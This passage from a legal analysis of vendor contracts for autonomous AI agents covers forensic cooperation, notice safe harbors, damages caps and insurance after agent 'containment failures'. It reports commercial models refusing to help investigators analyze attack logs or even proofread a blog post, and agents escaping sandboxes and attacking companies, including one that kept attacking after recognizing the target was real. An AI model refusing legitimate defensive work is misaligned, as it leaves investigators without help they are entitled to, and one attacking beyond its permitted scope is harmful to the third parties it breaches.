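Logs are of little use to a buyer that can't analyze them quickly. Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents and wanted to use AI models to help reconstruct what had happened. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands.

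Tom's Hardware identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and an earlier Opus. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Using its own computers also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. Willison (2026) complains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the filters were so broad that Fable 5 wouldn't even proofread a blog post about the incident.

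Kohel calls this a "guardrail paradox" and advises companies to have forensic tools that don't depend on commercial filters. Tarnfield sells plumbing parts and isn't going to run its own model, but it can ask a forensic firm whether it has one ready before hiring it. It can also ask the vendor for cooperation. An illustrative clause reads:

"Within 24 hours after Buyer or Vendor reasonably suspects a Containment Failure, Vendor will (a) give Buyer's investigators the relevant records in searchable form; (b) list the addresses, accounts and credentials the agent used; and (c) either give the investigators named in Annex E a model that will analyze attack data, or analyze the data itself as they direct. Buyer's investigators may use any other model for this work."

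The list in (b) may be the most valuable part. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their separate investigations on July 20 by comparing such details, without needing a complete account of the attack. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and had itself found the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside account that the agents used for storage.

Vendors will resist part (c) because they can't turn off their filters for everyone who claims to have an emergency. Naming the investigators in advance gives the vendor time to check them. The request also has precedent, since Anthropic already gives some early-access partners models with reduced safeguards for defensive work.

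The final sentence deals with two other problems. A vendor that helps investigate its own agent has an interest in the outcome, and Tarnfield may not want to send the vendor logs that contain working passwords. The clause can't bind other companies, though. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, but the models that refused to help were Anthropic's.

### Does strict notice discourage candor?

OpenAI and Anthropic published much more about their failures than they had to. Anthropic searched for incidents even though no victim had complained. If every case it found had led to customer claims, its lawyers might have advised against the search, or at least against publishing phrases like "should have". The security researcher Marcus Hutchins mocked OpenAI's July announcement, writing that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have prepared his press release instead of the marketing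 team (Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). He meant it as criticism, but customers would learn less from an announcement prepared by lawyers.

Anthropic says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly, and the July account turned out to be wrong about both the number of cases and the models' behavior. This is a good argument against penalizing honest mistakes in an early notice, because a contract that did so would encourage vendors to wait until they were certain.

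The argument is weaker against a duty to give notice at all. Voluntary disclosure was uneven in 2026, and Google's customers learned of its incidents from the press. An outcome warranty also makes the vendor liable whether or not it reports the failure, so silence pays only if the buyer never finds out. The contract should reduce the cost of reporting and raise the cost of silence. Illustrative safe-harbor wording could be:

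1. "A notice that Vendor gives in good faith is not an admission of breach or fault."
2. "Vendor is not liable for an error in a notice if it had reasonable grounds for the statement and corrects it within five business days after discovering the error."
3. "Buyer will keep each notice confidential for 30 days, but may inform its advisers, insurers and regulators, and anyone who needs the information to protect their systems."
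4. "Paragraphs 1 to 3 do not protect a late notice, and do not limit Buyer's claim for the Containment Failure itself."

The second paragraph would have protected Anthropic's July statement, as long as Anthropic corrected the incident count soon enough after the August discovery. The third paragraph borrows from California, which reports incidents only in an anonymized annual summary, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Tarnfield can't promise that much secrecy, because a supplier whose orders are disappearing needs to know why.

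Vendors will probably ask to delete the fourth paragraph. Even if a notice admits nothing, Tarnfield can use it to work out where to look in the logs, so a vendor that reports a failure may face a claim it could have avoided by keeping quiet. No safe harbor can remove the incentive to keep quiet without also removing the warranty. Tarnfield can offset that incentive by making the vendor pay for any loss that timely notice would have prevented. This would matter most under a diligence warranty, where a careful vendor might owe nothing for the escape but would still owe for losses caused by late notice.

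## What the buyer can recover

Once Tarnfield has proved a containment failure, the contract's other clauses determine how much money it gets. Suppose the vendor's faulty update comes in the second year of the contract and does more damage than in the earlier example. Over one weekend Tarnfield's agent gets into six suppliers' systems, corrupts their order records and posts a file of personal data on a public site.

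Tarnfield pays $400,000 to forensic investigators and $250,000 to notify the people whose data leaked. It loses $900,000 in profit while its own systems are down. The suppliers spend $3 million on repairs and want Tarnfield to pay. The total is $4.55 million, almost four times the annual fee.

### Did the breach cause the loss?

Under New York law, a breach must be a "substantial factor" in causing the damage, but not necessarily the only one. A recent example involves Blackbaud, which hosts donor records for charities and schools. In 2020 a hacker spent several months in its systems, and clients paid for their own investigations. Insurers covering 97 clients reimbursed some of the costs, then sued Blackbaud in the clients' place. Blackbaud had promised, among other things, "commercially reasonable" security procedures.

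A trial judge dismissed the insurers' suits against Blackbaud, partly because they had not linked the clients' expenses to a particular term of the contract. In *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc* (Seitz, 2026), the Delaware Supreme Court applied New York contract law and reversed, because it was enough for the insurers to allege that Blackbaud broke several security promises and then left its clients to investigate. The clients' costs included forensic firms, lawyers, mailings and credit monitoring, so they closely resemble Tarnfield's first two items.

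The court decided only that the claims could proceed, so Blackbaud can still rely on any limits in its contracts. Gross (2026), in *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery*, quotes a lawyer for insurers who lists liability caps and consequential losses among the open questions.

Tarnfield will probably find it hardest to recover costs it chose to incur. If the vendor offers to pay for an independent investigation and Tarnfield hires a second firm anyway, the vendor will argue that the breach did not cause the second bill. Tarnfield must also take reasonable steps to limit its losses. If it leaves the agent connected for a week after receiving notice, it will probably bear the cost of any damage the agent does that week.

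### Direct and consequential loss

Direct loss is the ordinary result of a breach, while consequential loss depends on the buyer's particular circumstances or dealings with others. Vendors usually exclude consequential loss, and the parties often disagree about whether a loss is direct or consequential.

Tarnfield's lost profit on its own sales is probably a consequential loss, and so is the cost of the suppliers' repairs, which many contracts also exclude by name. Forensics and notification costs are harder to classify. Tarnfield would argue that any customer whose agent escapes has to find out what it did. The vendor would reply that the bill depends on what data Tarnfield kept and which state laws apply to it.

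Listing the direct damages in the contract avoids this argument. For example, the clause could read: "The reasonable costs of investigating a Containment Failure, replacing credentials, notifying affected people and repairing third parties' systems are direct damages. Buyer's lost profits are also direct damages, set at $100,000 for each day Buyer's systems are down, for up to nine days."

Vendors fairly object that they can't know how much profit each customer makes, and the daily figure removes the need to know. Courts generally enforce an agreed sum if it was a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to measure, but not if it is a penalty. Tarnfield should therefore keep the calculation behind the $100,000.

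### Three contracts compared

Contract A caps recovery at twelve months' fees and excludes consequential and third-party losses. Contract B has a super-cap of three times the annual fees that covers every listed loss. Contract C has the same super-cap and adds an uncapped indemnity for third-party losses.

| Loss | Amount | Contract A | Contract B | Contract C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics | $400,000 | $400,000 | Covered | $400,000 |
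| Notification | $250,000 | $250,000 | Covered | $250,000 |
| Downtime | $900,000 | Excluded | Covered | $900,000 |
| Third-party repairs | $3,000,000 | Excluded | Covered | $3,000,000, under the indemnity |
| Total recovered | | $650,000 | $3,600,000 | $4,550,000 |
| Left with Tarnfield | | $3,900,000 | $950,000 | $0 |

The figures rest on these assumptions:

- The vendor broke the warranty, the breach caused every loss, and the amounts are reasonable.
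- Tarnfield paid $1.2 million in the twelve months before the breach.
- Under Contract A, forensics and notification are direct losses and downtime is consequential.
- The super-cap replaces the ordinary cap, and no exclusion applies to a listed loss.
- The indemnity covers all $3 million and does not use up any of the super-cap.
- The vendor can pay, and the figures leave out interest, legal fees and insurance.

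Under Contract A, the exclusions limit Tarnfield's recovery to $650,000, and it would recover the same amount if the cap were $10 million. A buyer that negotiates a super-cap but leaves the exclusions in place may therefore gain nothing.

Some of the assumptions greatly affect how much Tarnfield recovers. If a court treated the forensic costs as consequential losses, Tarnfield would recover only $250,000 under Contract A. If the downtime counted as a direct loss, Tarnfield's direct losses would be $1.55 million and the cap would reduce its recovery to $1.2 million. If indemnity payments counted toward the super-cap in Contract C, Tarnfield would recover $3.6 million, as under Contract B.

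The date also matters if the super-cap is a multiple of fees already paid. After seven monthly payments, three times the fees paid would be only $2.1 million. Tarnfield would still recover in full under Contract C, because its own losses are $1.55 million, but under Contract B it would recover $1.5 million less than the table shows. A fixed minimum, such as "the greater of $3.6 million and three times the annual fees", solves this.

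Tarnfield can use the table to decide what better terms are worth. If the chance of such a loss is 1% a year, moving from A to B is worth $29,500 a year, or about 2.5% of the fee. Moving from B to C is worth another $9,500. The vendor will put a higher price on the indemnity because an agent that got into a hospital could cause a far larger loss than the $3 million in this example.

### Will a vendor agree to a super-cap?

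EPIC's *Beyond the Sandbox* (2026), a guide from an insurance broker, reports that AI contracts now commonly require super-caps or uncapped indemnities for specific breaches, and that separate limits for data privacy and regulatory fines are becoming standard in enterprise deals. Morgan Lewis suggests keeping ordinary defects under the general cap and setting higher caps for named risks, such as breaches of confidentiality or data protection. Containment isn't among its examples, but Tarnfield can argue that it belongs there because, as with those risks, the possible loss is far larger than the fee, and because the vendor controls the safeguards.

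Because one flaw could affect every customer at once, the vendor may agree only if the contract also limits its total liability to all customers for one event. If that limit were $100 million and 1,000 customers each had a claim for $3.6 million, each would receive $100,000. Tarnfield would then recover less with its super-cap than it would under Contract A. It should ask that the total limit apply only to the part of a claim above the ordinary cap, so that it is never worse off than a customer on standard terms.

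### What the indemnity has to cover

The suppliers' $3 million is not automatically Tarnfield's loss. If Tarnfield did nothing wrong, some suppliers may have no legal claim against it. Tarnfield might pay them anyway because it needs their pipe fittings, but the vendor could then reply that it promised to cover legal claims, not goodwill payments.

EPIC recommends that an indemnity cover third-party claims "arising from the agent's autonomous performance". Tarnfield's contract should also cover payments made before anyone sues. The clause could read: "Vendor will defend Buyer against third-party claims arising from a Containment Failure and pay any resulting damages and settlements. Vendor will also reimburse reasonable repair costs that Buyer pays to an affected third party with Vendor's consent, which Vendor will not unreasonably withhold."

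The vendor needs the right to consent because Tarnfield could otherwise be generous to its suppliers at the vendor's expense. Tarnfield needs that right to be limited because a supplier that can't take orders won't wait months while the vendor investigates.

### When correction is the only remedy

Some contracts limit the buyer to one remedy. Modal's agreement allows only correction of the fault, and Kuali's allowed only termination and a refund. Neither would cover much of Tarnfield's $4.55 million loss. Under a clause like Modal's, the vendor could repair the egress filter by Monday morning and owe Tarnfield nothing more.

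Under section 2-719 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods, a remedy in the contract is optional unless the parties expressly make it exclusive. If an exclusive remedy fails "of its essential purpose", the buyer can use the Code's ordinary remedies instead. The usual example is a seller that promises only to repair a machine and then can't repair it.

That argument would be weak for Tarnfield, because a vendor that promptly repairs the filter has provided the remedy it promised. Even when an exclusive remedy fails, many courts, including some in New York, treat an exclusion of consequential loss as a separate term and still enforce it. Under section 2-719, such an exclusion stands unless it is unconscionable, which a business will struggle to prove when its loss is purely commercial. The section may not apply at all, since a hosted agent probably doesn't count as goods.

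A buyer is safer adding this sentence to the order form: "Correction of a Containment Failure does not replace Buyer's right to damages, and Buyer's remedies are cumulative."

### Breach without loss

Suppose the vendor warrants that no model in training can reach the internet, and one does. It breaks into a stranger's systems and causes $2 million of damage. Tarnfield's invoice agent works normally throughout.

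Tarnfield can prove a breach, but under New York law it would probably recover only nominal damages, often one dollar, and it would normally have to pay its own lawyers. The stranger lost $2 million but has no contract. Tarnfield could argue that it paid for a more careful vendor than it got, but it would be hard to show that the service was worth less after the break-in than before.

The parties could let people outside the contract enforce the warranty, but few vendors would agree, since anyone with a computer on the internet might then have a claim. A large fixed payment to Tarnfield would also be risky, because a court could treat $1 million for a harmless breach as a penalty. A modest fee reduction while a control remains broken is easier to defend.

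Tarnfield would get more from the right to leave the contract or to make the vendor repair the environment. It already wants the right to suspend both its use of the agent and its fees after a failure that affects the runtime. The table adds example terms for failures outside the runtime.

| Right | Illustrative wording | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Re-audit | "Vendor will pay an independent firm to retest the failed control within 60 days." | The control may pass and fail again later |
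| Fee reduction | "The monthly fee falls by 5% from the date of the failure until the control passes." | $5,000 a month is a small incentive for a large vendor |
| Termination | "Buyer may terminate if the control fails the retest, or if a second Containment Failure occurs within 12 months." | Tarnfield has to find another agent |
| Refund | "On termination, Vendor will refund prepaid fees for the unused term and cancel any remaining commitment." | It returns money but compensates for no loss |

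Tarnfield needs the express right to terminate because a failure that never affected its service might not otherwise be a serious enough breach to end the contract. Vendors will worry that customers could use a trivial failure to leave a contract they regret. The retest addresses that worry because a vendor that repairs the control keeps the customer, at least the first time.

EPIC also recommends a transition period, typically about 90 days, in which the old vendor helps the customer move to a new one. After a containment failure, this could leave the customer with the escaped agent for three more months. The contract should let Tarnfield switch off the agent and revoke its credentials on the first day while still receiving the vendor's help with its records and settings.

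### When a court will set a cap aside

A customer facing a low liability cap will often allege gross negligence or willful misconduct. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* explains that these allegations involve recklessness by someone who knows of a risk of severe damage and disregards it.

New York courts don't let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own gross negligence. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a fire alarm company's dispatcher had ignored signals from a burning Manhattan skyscraper. The Court of Appeals held that a clause excluding liability, or limiting it to a nominal sum, would not protect the company if it had been grossly negligent.

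In a 2020 case about mortgage securities, the same court narrowed the rule for breach of contract claims. Gross negligence makes a clause unenforceable if it removes liability altogether or limits it to a nominal amount, but doesn't invalidate every limit on remedies. Tarnfield's ordinary cap of $1.2 million is about a quarter of its loss, so it probably isn't nominal. A New York court might enforce the cap even if the vendor was grossly negligent, unless the contract provides otherwise, as OpenAI's published terms do.

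The largest current dispute over such a cap is *Delta v. CrowdStrike*, in Georgia. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Delta canceled 7,000 flights and says it lost over $500 million out of pocket. The companies' 2022 contract caps liability and excludes consequential loss. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the cap to limit any surviving claims to "single-digit-millions", according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*.

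On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike had released the update without minimal testing or a staged rollout, and had installed it although Delta had chosen not to receive automatic updates. The judge rejected Delta's claim that CrowdStrike's statements before the 2022 contract had fraudulently induced Delta to sign. She was also unpersuaded by Delta's arguments against the economic loss rule, which generally stops a company from using tort law to recover a loss that its contract covers. She wrote that if two sophisticated businesses had wanted to avoid that rule, "they could have clearly done so".

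KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, a Reuters story, reports that Delta can pursue "much of its lawsuit", while Transportation Today's headline suggests a defeat for Delta. The Reuters account seems more useful for a buyer, because gross negligence is the claim that most threatens the cap. But the judge tested only Delta's allegations, under a Georgia standard that makes dismissal difficult.

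CrowdStrike's quarterly report for the period to April 30, 2026 still describes discovery in the case, the exchange of evidence before trial, as "ongoing". Almost two years after the outage, Delta did not know whether it would recover a few million dollars or a few hundred million. A company of Tarnfield's size probably couldn't afford such a long lawsuit.

### Whose state of mind?

Kohel warns that negligence and willful misconduct fit autonomous systems as poorly as unauthorized access does. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after recognizing that it was real. If an employee had done that in the course of the job, a court could often attribute the employee's knowledge to the employer. But a model is neither an employee nor a legal person, and the law hasn't settled whether its reasoning can count as the vendor's intent.

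Proving willful misconduct is also a problem. If a buyer quoted a transcript as evidence, the vendor's lawyers could cite Anthropic's September concession about inferring what Claude believes from what it writes.

What the vendor's staff knew and did is better evidence. Judge Ellerbe considered the alleged lack of testing and a public admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong". In the Hugging Face case, the comparable fact would be that OpenAI's on-call staff decided in June to let the evaluation continue after an alert. That somewhat resembles the conduct of the dispatcher who ignored the fire signals, although OpenAI's staff did investigate. The open connections in Irregular's tests look more like ordinary carelessness, because nobody had noticed them.

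This approach will work less well as vendors automate their responses. If a monitoring model dismisses an alert, the vendor could argue that no human knew about it and that nobody was reckless. A clause could read: "A decision about a containment alert is Vendor's decision, whether a person or an automated system makes it." The vendor would then have to defend the decision on its merits, but a reasonable mistake by the monitor would not count as misconduct.

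Better still, Tarnfield can make its recovery independent of anyone's state of mind by having the super-cap apply to every containment failure, "whatever any person or model knew or intended". If Tarnfield wants unlimited liability for the worst conduct, it can tie that to an event it can prove from the log, such as a breach of the promise to pause within 30 minutes of a serious alert.

### Tarnfield's own insurance

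Under Contract A, Tarnfield bears $3.9 million of its loss unless an insurer pays. It would first claim on its cyber policy. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that traditional cyber policies cover forensic investigations, legal costs, system recovery and business interruption, which is commonly the largest part of a claim.

But most of these policies are written for a specific security event, such as unauthorized access or an attack on a server. Insurers are still working out whether an autonomous AI system fits their definition of an attacker, and MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among those reviewing their wording. Tarnfield's agent had a valid login and left through a flaw in the vendor's controls, so an insurer could argue that nobody had attacked Tarnfield. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang,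 2026) starts with the deletion of PocketOS's databases, which also involved a company's own agent and no intruder. Before renewal, Tarnfield should ask its insurer to confirm in writing that covered events include unauthorized acts by an agent that Tarnfield or its vendor operates.

Cyber insurance can cover losses from a vendor's failure. United Airlines claimed on its policies after the CrowdStrike outage, and seven insurers paid (Insurance Business, 2026, *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*). United is suing the eighth, Homesite, for its $5 million share. Homesite sees the claim as double recovery and has asked a federal court to rule that it owes nothing (Romero, 2026, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*). Tarnfield should record which loss each payment covers, since it can't recover the same dollar of loss from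 both its insurer and its vendor.

An insurer that pays can usually take over the claim against the vendor, as the insurers of Blackbaud's clients did. It gets no better rights than Tarnfield had, so under Contract A it could recover at most $650,000. A lawyer quoted by Gross expects insurers to look more closely at customers' vendor contracts for this reason. Another expects vendors to change their contracts to limit such suits. Tarnfield should ask its insurer before accepting such a limit, because giving up the insurer's right to sue could endanger Tarnfield's cover.

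General liability insurance would probably help little, because it mainly covers bodily injury and damage to physical property, and standard forms generally don't treat electronic data as property. A policy may now also exclude AI. In January 2026 ISO, which drafts standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that the definition covers models that can create content such as text, images or code, and expects disputes over how far the exclusion extends. An agent that works by writing commands could easily fall within the exclusion.

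*Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that similar exclusions are spreading through professional liability policies. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it, and that most companies have not bought AI-specific cover. Her company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but ISO's new form supports her claim that insurers are moving toward excluding AI.

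### Insurance written for agents

Specialist insurance is growing, though much of it addresses problems other than escape from a sandbox. Rooprai and Saini describe policies from Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL for risks such as poor model performance, false outputs and infringement of intellectual property.

Armilla comes closer with a policy that offers limits of up to $25 million and covers damage by AI agents to third parties' property. Tarnfield would need to ask whether "property" includes a supplier's corrupted order records. Fortune (2025) described a plan by the start-up AIUC to combine a safety standard for agents, independent audits and liability insurance, with lower premiums for safer systems. If insurers charged less for better containment, vendors would have a financial reason to pass the re-audit Tarnfield wants.

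A separate AI policy can create a dispute over which policy pays, because an escaped agent could be a cyber incident, a technology service failure and an AI error at once. The insurer Chaucer and Armilla addressed this in February 2026 with a joint product whose preset rules divide a loss between its cyber, technology and AI cover (Araullo, 2026, *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*). Armilla assigns losses caused by a security breach to the cyber policy and AI-specific liability to a separate one. A buyer with policies from unrelated insurers should ask each insurer which policy would pay first.

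### Can the vendor pay?

A small vendor may need insurance to honor Contract C. EPIC reports that most enterprise buyers are starting to require AI vendors to carry technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims that a service failed and is often combined with cyber cover. EPIC advises basing the limit on the worst plausible loss rather than the contract's value. For Tarnfield, that suggests a limit of at least $4.55 million.

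The vendor's other customers may also have claims that depend on the same policy. If one flaw led to equal claims from 1,000 customers, a $25 million policy would pay each $25,000. Many liability policies also exclude obligations that a company takes on only by contract, which could include an outcome warranty or an uncapped indemnity. Insurance generally doesn't cover deliberate wrongdoing either, so a customer that proves willful misconduct might overcome the liability cap but lose access to the insurance.

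A vendor can buy insurance specifically for a warranty. CrowdStrike gives customers of one of its services a limited warranty that covers certain costs of a security breach, and has bought insurance to reduce its exposure. It reports no material costs so far from its warranties and indemnities. Tarnfield could ask for similar insurance: "Vendor will maintain at least $5 million of insurance that covers its liability under the containment warranty and the related indemnity, with no exclusion for the autonomous acts of AI systems, and will give Buyer the insurer's written confirmation before the Effective Date."
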